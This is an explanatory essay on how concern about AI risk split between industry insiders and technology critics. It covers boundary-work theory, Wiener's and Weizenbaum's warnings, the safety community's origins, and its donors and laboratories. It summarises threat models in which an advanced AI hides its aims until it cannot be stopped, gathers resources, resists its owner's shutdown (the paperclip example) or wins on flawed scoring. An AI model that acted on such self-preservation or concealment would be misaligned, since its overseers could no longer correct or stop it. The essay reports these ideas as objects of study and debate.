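# How concern about AI risk came to be split between industry insiders and technology critics

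## What are the two camps, and what is boundary-work?

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and advocates who study the harm artificial intelligence can do. People in AI safety work mainly on the danger that advanced AI escapes human control, helps someone cause a catastrophe, or brings about human extinction. People in AI ethics work mainly on harms from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Both communities draw on older work in the ethics of technology, the social study of science and safety engineering, and both took shape as fields from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). The public has come to associate fear of catastrophe with industry insiders, meaning people who work for, founded or fund a company building advanced AI. It associates concern about present harms with technology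 critics, whose public role is to question the industry's power and claims.

A newcomer can easily miss the division. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts that until shortly before then, Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks this is an exaggeration, but closer to the truth than he would like.

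### A runaway machine and a wrongful refusal

Häggström traces the central worry in AI safety to the claim that people could fairly soon build a machine far better than themselves at the kinds of thinking needed to take power. Unless its makers give it goals that fit human welfare, it may pursue others. Almost any goal, however harmless it sounds, would give the machine reasons to keep itself running and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. It would also have a reason to hide its aims until nobody could stop it. Writers in the field call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Häggström grants that nobody has strictly proved that such a machine would acquire alien goals, but he thinks the published arguments are strong enough that it would be foolish to ignore them.

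The typical worry in AI ethics is backed by documented cases. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, Michigan's automated system for processing unemployment claims, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. One review found that the system had decided 40,195 cases without human involvement and that 85 percent of those decisions were wrong, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*. The accused faced penalties that included a 400 percent charge, and the agency's funds rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. A separate state review, which covered only some of the flagged cases, found an error rate of 93 percent, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

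In hiring, the facts are still in dispute. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, alleging that its AI recommendations discriminated by race, age and disability. Four more plaintiffs, all over forty, alleged that they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and employers had rejected them almost every time without an interview, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. The May 2025 order let the age claim go forward as a collective action. Mobley had to meet only a low standard at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group, calling itself "a software vendor that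 made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) contrasts tangible harm with anticipation. Michigan's claimants can be named and can ask for their money back. The escape of a machine has not yet harmed anyone, so safety researchers argue from theory, forecasts and experiments on existing systems. Someone used to one kind of evidence may well find the other unconvincing, but a person could hold both worries without contradiction. Häggström finds the antagonism strange on its face, since both camps want AI to benefit society. Yet *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) puts the share of collaborations that stay within one camp at 83.1 percent.

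### Drawing the line around science

One explanation for such distance comes from the sociology of science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, began with the old philosophical question of what separates science from other ways of seeking knowledge. Karl Popper answered that scientific theories are the ones that observation could refute. Robert Merton pointed to the social norms scientists share. By the early 1980s, many scholars thought all such attempts had failed, because each proposed criterion either fit activities nobody calls science or excluded some of what scientists actually do.

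Gieryn noticed that people draw a line between science and non-science anyway. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American research, funds some physicists but no psychics. Because money and careers depend on these decisions, Gieryn asked how scientists draw the line and what they gain by it, rather than where it truly lies. He called this line-drawing boundary-work. Scientists select certain characteristics of their methods, values or organisation and present them to the public and politicians in contrast with some rival, and so win authority or resources, or stay free of outside control. Gieryn compares the rival to a foil in fiction, such as Watson, who helps readers understand Sherlock Holmes by contrast.

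He expects boundary-work in three situations. The first is when a profession wants to expand its authority into a domain that others claim. Its members then heighten the contrast with their rivals. The main example is John Tyndall's campaign for science in Victorian England.

When members of a profession want to monopolise authority, they expel competitors who claim the same title by labelling them "pseudo" or "amateur". In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists said they could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, and many people accepted them as scientists. The city's anatomists and their allies objected that the theory was too vague to test and that its supporters appealed to popular opinion rather than to experts. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, replied that anyone could check the theory by observing nature. But he failed to get a university chair in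 logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section.

The remaining occasion for boundary-work is a threat to professionals' autonomy, which they meet by blaming outsiders for bad consequences. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was profiting from American research and wanted tighter controls on scientific communication. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences responded by drawing a sharp boundary between basic and applied work. It argued that universities produce basic knowledge, which had contributed very little to the problem, and blamed espionage, equipment sales and illegal trade. But when the same panel argued for more research funding, it blurred that boundary by stressing how much military and civilian technology owes to basic science.

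### Tyndall's two descriptions of science

Tyndall succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London, where his job included lecturing to the public. Scientists in Victorian England had few posts and poor facilities. Tyndall wanted more public support for scientists but faced two obstacles, the authority of the Church and the achievements of engineers.

The clergy had influence over schools and universities and over how people explained natural events. When cholera or cattle plague struck, the government would ask a senior churchman to call a national day of prayer, and when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited prayer. Tyndall encouraged an experiment that would compare one hospital's death rates before and after the nation prayed for it, but nobody ever ran it. In this quarrel, Tyndall described science as *empirical*. He said that scientists check their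 theories against observed facts, while theologians resent being asked to. He also called science useful, and said religion's domain was poetry and emotion.

Engineers were a different kind of obstacle. Many Britons believed that the craftsmen who produced steam engines and telegraphs had done so without help from scientific research, which made research look like a poor use of public money. Praising science for its facts and usefulness would hardly have set it apart from engineering, so here Tyndall described science as *theoretical*. He told a Glasgow audience in 1876 that a brewer had learned from long experience which conditions led to success but not why, and could not explain what had gone wrong when his beer turned sour. Scientists, by contrast, looked for the laws that govern the visible facts.

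Tyndall also argued against the engineers that science needs no practical justification, any more than Homer's *Iliad* does. Gieryn sees two advantages in this appeal to culture. It avoided an argument often made by William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, that government need not pay for research because industrialists who invested in it would recover their money through profits. It also suited Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the country's elite and had less use for science as a way of making money.

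So the same man described science at different times as empirical and as theoretical, as useful and as above mere use. Each description was true, since scientists both observe and theorise, and only some of their work has applications.

### Strains, interests and the charge of bad faith

To explain Tyndall, Gieryn combines two kinds of theory that sociologists had often treated as competitors. Interest theories, which he associates with Karl Marx and Karl Mannheim, explain what people say by what they gain from saying it. Strain theories, which he associates with Talcott Parsons, explain it by the conflicting demands of the speaker's role. For example, a business leader might praise free enterprise to defend privilege, or to cope with the conflict between the demands of the job and the wider values of society.

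In Gieryn's account, the strains come from society's expectation that scientists be both practical and disinterested, and both expert and open to everyone's scrutiny. An honest scientist therefore always has more than one true description of science available, and interests determine which one is used. The strains explain why Tyndall had two descriptions, but not why he used the empirical one against the clergy and the theoretical one against the engineers. If only interests mattered, he could have said anything that helped him, and it would be hard to understand why audiences believed him. Gieryn objects that a pure interest theory assumes an implausibly gullible public and a thoroughly cynical scientific community. He therefore denies that Tyndall, the anatomists or the Academy's panel acted in "bad faith", since they were choosing among true descriptions.

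Gieryn has less evidence for the part about selection than for the part about supply. He works from Tyndall's public addresses and popular writings, and infers the role of interests from how well each description suited its occasion. He himself says only that effectiveness "apparently" guided the choice. Almost any public statement suits its speaker in some way, so anyone who uses this method to look for an interest will probably find one.

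Showing that people benefit from a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. Philosophers call rejecting a claim merely because of where it comes from the genetic fallacy. Gieryn observes that the Academy panel's advice served scientists' professional interests, and he leaves it to the public and its legislators to debate whether the advice was also good for national security. The Edinburgh quarrel is a clearer case. The anatomists may well have stood to lose reputation and opportunities if Combe succeeded, but phrenology was also wrong, and the philosopher William Hamilton had run experiments whose results went against Combe's claims about the brain.

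A speaker's interests matter when listeners have little evidence beyond the speaker's word. If a company announces that its unreleased model is dangerous and lets nobody examine it, the company's gain from the announcement is a fair reason for doubt. Its motives matter much less once outsiders can run the tests themselves. The same applies to a critic who gains an audience by calling the danger a fantasy.

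Both camps in the AI dispute use explanations of this kind on each other. Critics of AI safety often make the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on speculative catastrophe takes attention and money from harms already happening. Some go further and say that insiders raise the catastrophe *in order to* distract. This is an interest explanation, so it needs evidence about motives, which the plain distraction argument does not. On the other side, Häggström speculates about the psychological reasons AI ethicists dismiss existential risk. He rightly does so only after arguing at length that the risk is real, but the speculation is worth no more than that argument, because readers who remain unconvinced don't need a psychological explanation for other people's doubts.

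### Shared beliefs and shared words

Gieryn expected to find boundary-work between disciplines and specialties within science as well as between science and non-science, so the idea can apply to two communities that both study AI. It explains less about what holds each community together. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for this. In *Introduction*, Haas (1992) defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Such networks gain influence when officials face a technical problem they do not understand and turn to specialists to interpret it. If members of the network then take government posts, their way of seeing the problem can become the official one.

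Ahmed and colleagues (2024) apply the term to AI safety in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They trace the community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. They argue that members sustain the community through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Their definition is looser than Haas's because it requires shared values and methods but not recognised expertise. The difference matters because the two camps are partly fighting over whose expertise deserves recognition. The term arguably fits AI ethics too, since that field has its own principles of fairness and accountability and its own academic conferences.

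People who share neither values nor methods can still work together, often with the help of what sociologists call a boundary object, which is close to the opposite of boundary-work. A boundary object is flexible enough to serve each group's purposes and stable enough for all of them to recognise it. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum in Berkeley whose research depended on professional biologists, amateur collectors, university administrators and a wealthy patron. All of them dealt with the same things, such as the species and habitats of California. Those things meant something different to each group, but they gave the groups enough in common to cooperate without first reaching a consensus.

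Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that the phrase "AI safety" works this way in politics. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety included protection from discrimination and bias. In California's 2024 bill SB 1047, it meant mainly the prevention of mass casualties and huge financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. In the wide sense, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) spell out in *What Is AI Safety?*, any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, so research into Michigan's benefits system would qualify. But they find that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

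"Insider" and "critic" are also loose labels. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the best-known researchers in AI ethics, both worked at Google, which Gebru left in a public dispute in 2020. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of the argument that advanced AI could kill everyone, built his career outside the AI companies. Some critics also take long-term risks seriously. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation focused on the present effects of AI, does so but objects to making artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) the only subject of debate.

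## How did fear of runaway AI pass from outside critics to technologists and donors?

In the late 1940s, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), feared both that machines would escape human control and that they would put people out of work, and he treated the two as parts of one problem. During the Second World War he had helped design an antiaircraft gun, and from that work he and his colleagues developed cybernetics, the science of feedback and control. Soon after the war, according to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, he began to write and lecture about the social and ethical consequences of cybernetics. When a researcher asked him for a paper that would help with guided missiles, Wiener (1947) refused in an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*.

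### Wiener's two warnings

In August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, after a large corporation had asked him whether it should go into automatic control mechanisms. *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949) sets out the advice he could have given the company, which was to build a small, cheap, fast computer that takes readings from instruments, moves the machinery and checks the result. He wrote that this would lead to "the factory without employees" and that, with industry organised as it was, the unemployment would be disastrous. He guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers into the armed services.

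Wiener turned the company down, but he didn't think refusing was enough. He expected other people to have the same ideas soon, and he thought that if he stayed out of it, the technology would go to owners less friendly to labour. So he offered to help Reuther without pay. The union could make the machines itself and keep the profits for workers, or it could try to suppress them, and Wiener would support either course. If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener expected to look for a company with a decent labour policy, though he admitted he knew of none that was both honest enough and strong enough. Decades later, people who feared AI founded companies for much the same reasons.

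*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* recounts that Wiener's approaches to labour leaders frustrated him and never led to the joint planning he wanted. From the 1960s, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs to automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, but in the long run automation did not raise overall unemployment nearly as much as Wiener had feared. He gave business managers the same warning, and Time's *Come the Revolution* notes that people had often dismissed him as an alarmist.

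Also in 1949, an editor at *The New York Times* asked Wiener for an essay on the coming age of machines. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Wiener predicts in the surviving draft both mass unemployment and machines that do what people ask for instead of what they should have asked for. The editor rejected two drafts and suggested combining them, but Wiener declined.

Wiener (1960) gave the fullest version of the warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. He set out to refute the common belief that a machine can produce only what somebody put into it. His main example was a checkers program developed at IBM. A simple checkers program gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops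 from time to time to review its past games and resets the weights to those that would have fitted the wins best. After ten to twenty hours of this, the IBM program could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any such machine, but he argued that they might not understand it in time. A machine that acts much faster than its operators can do damage before they know to switch it off. He compared it to a car that hits a wall before the driver senses the danger. The damage does not require malice. A bottle factory programmed to maximise production may bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. If the military trains a machine on war games, and the rules for winning do not match what the country really wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the nation. Wiener therefore wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose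 they put into a machine "is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's second argument was about intelligence itself. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent enough to help and obedient, but he thought nobody could have both in full. He reasoned that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. As machines improved, he expected them to come closer to dominating people in the same way. A post on the web forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, later remarked that these passages overlap strongly with the forum's own discussions of AI risk.

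Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

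Samuel's reply works better against Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves than against his example of the bottle factory. The comparison suggests a machine with wishes of its own, and nothing in a checkers program supported that. But the bottle factory, like the checkers program, has no will and follows its instructions exactly. Samuel could be right that every move his program made followed from his own rules and still be unable to foresee the move that beat him.

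Wiener, a professor who refused to work for industry, raised the fear, and the man in industry dismissed it. These roles are the reverse of those in the dispute the public knows today. Though Wiener was outside industry, he was a pioneer of the field, and Pessimists Archive points out that newspapers took his predictions seriously for that reason.

### Weizenbaum's heresy and a villa on Lake Como

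Joseph Weizenbaum also began as an expert. At MIT in the mid-1960s, he wrote Eliza, now regarded as the first chatbot, which picked out keywords in what people typed and turned them into questions, like a psychotherapist. His secretary knew it was a program but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. He was appalled when psychiatrists began to discuss using such programs on patients. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, even if they can.

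John McCarthy, who had helped to organise the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review and accused its author of a "more-human-than-thou" attitude. He argued that if a computer psychotherapist cured people, using one would be moral.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy, in reviewing his book, had tried to explain why he held his views instead of answering them. McCarthy had traced the book to "new left" politics and warned readers of a struggle over jobs at MIT. On treatment by machine, Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that the question is what harm comes with the cure. He feared that patients would learn to see themselves as objects. He denied having said that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In the book he set no limit on a computer's intelligence,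 but argued that it would always be alien to some human concerns, because a machine does not grow up among people as a child does.

They also disagreed about surveillance. McCarthy took the book to say that the Pentagon paid for speech recognition research so that it could listen to telephone calls, and he called the claim baseless. Weizenbaum replied that he had actually said the Pentagon wanted an automated battlefield, but that once the technology existed, governments would use it to eavesdrop. He cited newspaper reports that the National Security Agency was already sorting other kinds of messages by computer.

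Weizenbaum thus kept only part of Wiener's concern. He worried about what people would hand over to machines and about the power of the institutions that owned them, but he said little about machines seizing power. He ended his reply by remarking that it was no wonder the two men talked past one another.

Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, uses archives to show that historians' usual account of a lone heretic facing a united profession is too simple. In June 1972, ten men from AI research and related industries, including McCarthy, met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who ran AI research at Edinburgh, had persuaded the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for the meeting. He circulated a paper by Weizenbaum and asked the participants, in a questionnaire, when machines would match adult humans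 and whether there was a serious "risk of an ultimate 'take-over'".

An outline of the discussions lists loss of control over systems too complex to understand, help for "political megalomaniacs", new means of detecting and coercing citizens, and cut-throat competition between countries. The group did not separate runaway machines from abuses of power. But the remedies they proposed were mostly more research, such as work on programs that could understand other programs. The statement they all signed called for no action, on the ground that the field needed more time to develop.

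Powell calls the argument that it was too early "disingenuous". She notes that Michie first proposed a meeting about threats and later widened it to include benefits, while he was fighting a government review (the Lighthill report) that threatened his funding. The timing suggests that money mattered, but she attributes McCarthy's motives to his politics and his confidence that AI would help solve the problems it created. She also says that historians need more research to tell how the two influences affected each participant. Michie did, however, ask for £4,000 for a two-year study and try in three different years to hold a second conference, with little support from his colleagues. These efforts suggest that he did not simply want the subject to go away.

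### The enthusiasts take over the fear

Samuel felt safe because he expected machines to do only what programmers told them to. Anyone who expected far more of machines would have more to fear, and for the next few decades those who expected the most were mostly enthusiasts.

One of the papers Michie circulated at Lake Como was by Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with him at Bletchley Park. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would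 be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good put that condition in a subordinate clause, and he opened by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. Late in life he changed his mind. In 1998 he wrote that "survival" should perhaps be replaced with "extinction", according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013).

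Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this moment the Singularity because nobody could see what would come after it. Vinge took the danger seriously but doubted that anyone could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation gave such an advantage in business or war that a country that banned it would only ensure that others got it first. Wiener had used a similar argument to explain why refusing work was not enough, but he concluded that he should go to a trade union.

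Some of Vinge's keenest readers were extropians, a mostly libertarian circle that formed around the philosopher Max More in the late 1980s. They hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. From 1991 they argued on an email list, whose contributors in the 1990s included Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. All three later shaped the debate on AI risk. Few extropians worked in AI research, and most welcomed the prospect of machine intelligence.

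In 2000, the year the computer scientist Bill Joy urged researchers to give up some dangerous technologies altogether, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He was twenty, and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, funded the institute. He wanted to build a program that would improve its own code until it became superintelligent, and he wanted it soon. At first he supposed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out for itself what was right. By 2001, when he published *Creating Friendly AI*, he thought that the designers would have to take great care over the program's goals. This looked harder the more he worked on it, and the institute moved from building the machine to studying how anyone could build it safely. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

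So AI safety began among people who wanted superintelligence and became frightened of their own project. This helps explain the field's mixture of terror and enthusiasm, which critics find suspicious. It is reasonable to feel both about a machine if you think it could end disease if it worked and kill everyone if it did not.

Bostrom gave these ideas academic form. In a 2002 paper he described existential risks as a category, and in a 2003 paper he imagined a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its only goal is to make paperclips. Unlike Wiener's bottle factory, which bankrupted its owner, Bostrom's example involved a machine clever enough to stop its owner from closing the factory. He became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* was a *New York Times* bestseller, according to the Future of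 Life Institute's *BAGI bios* (2019).

### Famous people who were not AI experts

Before 2014, most AI researchers who had considered runaway AI were not worried about it. *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* describes a 2009 meeting where experts discussed hazards such as computer viruses that evade removal, but concluded that self-aware machines like those in films were unlikely. *The New York Times* summed up their view as "we are a long way from Hal", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

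Bostrom's book reached people who had much larger audiences than any researcher. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates later said he agreed with Musk, according to a report that Transcend republished. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race. By December, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) noted that the media were buzzing with the subject.

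Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls such people "expanding experts" because they have real authority in one field and use it in another, where their knowledge is doubtful. He follows their warnings through the press from 2014 to 2018 and into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate and recommends that governments bring them in.

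The description fits Hawking, and it fits Gates and Musk fairly well, but it fits others badly, such as Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who was voicing concern by 2015. People giving the warnings could also point to a survey of the most-cited AI scientists. According to the World Economic Forum article, these scientists strongly expected machines able to do most human jobs to arrive this century, though they thought the date very hard to predict. The survey was weaker evidence than it sounded, because Bostrom was one of the two people who ran it and only 29 of the 100 scientists replied. Scientists could also expect such machines without expecting them to cause a disaster.

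Galanos explains how the fear reached ministers and newspaper readers, but says less about whether the famous commentators were wrong. They were repeating arguments that other people had developed over half a century, and expertise in building the AI systems of 2014 would not have settled what much more capable systems might do. But the commentators had a lasting effect on the public, because the people best known for warning of AI catastrophe were now rich men from the technology industry.

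### Gifts, investments and the founding of the laboratories

The early money came from people who had made fortunes in technology. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began supporting the Singularity Institute in 2006 and gave it more than $1 million over the following years. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and became another large donor. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and grant-making group in the United States, in 2014.

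In January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects, many of them at universities. These sums were small by industry standards, but for the first time an ordinary computer scientist could apply for a grant to work on AI safety.

Open Philanthropy soon outspent every other donor. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is close to effective altruism and mainly gives away the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a charity little more than a year old. The foundation wrote that it expected to do more good through its partnership with OpenAI than through the money, and that its director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. It also disclosed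 that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister.

The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave on an even larger scale, but briefly. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to spend at least $100 million that year on improving the long-term future, with AI among its top priorities. In November his exchange went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Ahmed and colleagues argue that his money helped spread the community's ideas to a wide public, and that the community survived the loss. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, a publication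 about AI.

Some of the people who feared AI funded companies building it as well as research into its dangers. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Thiel, Tallinn and Musk were early investors. Legg, its chief scientist, told LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Musk said that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them. DeepMind also hired researchers whom universities would not have hired to work on AI risk. Transformer describes the company in those years as a place where people could pursue AI alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) with more money, time and prestige than a university could give them.

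Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 gave other worried people a new reason to act. Sam Altman, an investor in start-up companies, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A few months later, in May 2015, he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. The email became public in their later lawsuit. That December the two men and others announced OpenAI as a charity that would share its research with the world. Its backers, who included Thiel, pledged $1 billion.

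Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first investment round of $124 million. The next year Bankman-Fried's businesses invested about $500 million, and administrators later sold that stake for more than $1.3 billion to repay his creditors. Anthropic has published two main arguments for its existence. The first is that researchers need the most powerful models to study the dangers those models pose, and outsiders can rarely get access to them. The second is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have some leading developers who care about safety than to leave the field to those who don't. A company in that position may also be able to influence its rivals and the law.

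This argument depends heavily on the word "regardless", that is, on the technology coming at the same speed whatever a cautious person does. If another well-funded competitor makes everyone hurry, joining the race may do a great deal of harm.

People close to the field made this objection before OpenAI existed. In the 2013 paper "Racing to the Precipice", Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of it, in which several teams are trying to build the first superintelligent machine. Each team has a certain level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between zero and one. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its machine works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team does best if it wins safely, less well if a rival wins safely, and worst in a disaster.

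Each team must therefore decide how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. The paper found that the danger can increase when there are more teams, because each has more rivals to beat, and when the teams are more hostile to each other. More surprisingly, it can also increase when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that sees a rival close behind knows that caution could lose it the race.

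When OpenAI was announced, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raised a similar worry about its promise of openness. He argued that if AI improved suddenly from roughly human ability to something far greater, a careful team would need a lead over its rivals to have time to test what it had built, and that a company that published everything would lose that lead.

The founders could answer that the model leaves out much of what they hoped to do. It assumes that safety only slows a team down, but a method that one company discovers can also make its competitors' systems safer, and a company known for caution may persuade governments to require it of everyone. The model does not measure how large these benefits are compared with the harm of adding another competitor.

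Events since then have given the objectors some support. Transformer reports that from about 2022, as DeepMind and OpenAI brought products to market and sped up their race, they restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described layers of lawyers, policy staff and communications officers who reviewed papers mainly for how they would look. It is difficult to tell whether the race would have been slower without these companies. It is also difficult to test the founders' belief that somebody else would have built the technology anyway, although their own companies were soon among the main reasons to believe it.

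The donors, researchers and executives were by now often friends, housemates or relatives, which led to the charge that such ties corrupt their warnings about AI. The ties also meant that by the early 2020s someone who feared AI was quite likely to have a job at an AI company or a grant from somebody who owned part of one, whereas in 2000 such a person might have been a professor with a book contract.

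### How the community keeps itself going

Ahmed and colleagues begin their account of this community with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds web forums about the future of AI, and decides to spend her career on reducing the danger. She takes a job building large language models at a technology company, and in her spare time reads papers on how to make them safer. Ahmed and colleagues say her path closely resembles a real one, and argue that the activities that sustain the community reinforce one another.

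Forums and career advice bring people into work on AI risk. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky and others started in 2009, became the main place to discuss alignment. 80,000 Hours, a charity founded in Oxford in 2011, advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. A reader persuaded by an argument on a forum could find a list of relevant jobs at 80,000 Hours.

Forecasting then makes the danger seem urgent. Donors use estimates of when AI will match people, and of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, to decide what to fund, and students use them to judge how much time they have. The practice is older than the community. Powell likens modern surveys used to justify concern about advanced AI to Michie's questionnaires of the early 1970s, and argues that such quantified forecasts tend to draw attention to extreme outcomes. Forecasts do at least record beliefs that others can check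 later.

Research papers turn the moral concern into technical problems that an engineer can work on, such as how to make a model follow instructions reliably. Prize competitions bring in newcomers and reward particular kinds of answer. In September 2022, two months before it collapsed, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of AI risk. This was a real invitation to disagree, though the size of the prize depended on how far the fund's opinions moved.

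Other fields also have career advisers, conferences and prizes, but in this one unusually few people backed them, and the same donors often paid for the advice, the forecasts, the research and the prizes. A student could go from a first forum post to a paid position without having to convince anyone who did not already share the concern. Ahmed and colleagues add that members have since spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence how others think about AI.

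### What the universities' absence did

Most academics avoided the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. LessWrong added to the suspicion because it also carried posts on transhumanism and eugenics, and confident claims that AI systems would be perfectly rational agents. Yudkowsky had no degree and had published a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, though several prominent researchers credit it with drawing them to the subject.

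The research also faced practical obstacles. Nobody could run an experiment on a superintelligent machine in 2005, and university departments have little use for young scholars who cannot publish experiments or proofs in recognised journals. By the time researchers could experiment on powerful models, only companies could afford to train them. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so even non-profit groups turned to private donors.

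Older foundations' decisions are harder to explain, because few of them recorded why they didn't fund something. The Lake Como meeting suggests one reason. Before paying for it, the Rockefeller Foundation asked established scholars such as Jacob Bronowski whether it was worth supporting, and a foundation official at the villa thought the group "badly needed" anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers, as Powell reports. A foundation that relies on recognised experts will fund a subject when those experts vouch for it. In the early 2000s almost none of them would have vouched for the Singularity Institute, but rich individuals who had read the arguments themselves didn't need expert approval to fund it.

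Universities always had some part in the field, but even there it depended largely on the same small group of donors. Oxford and Cambridge had institutes, and Tallinn had co-founded the one at Cambridge. Russell opened a centre at Berkeley in 2016 with more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

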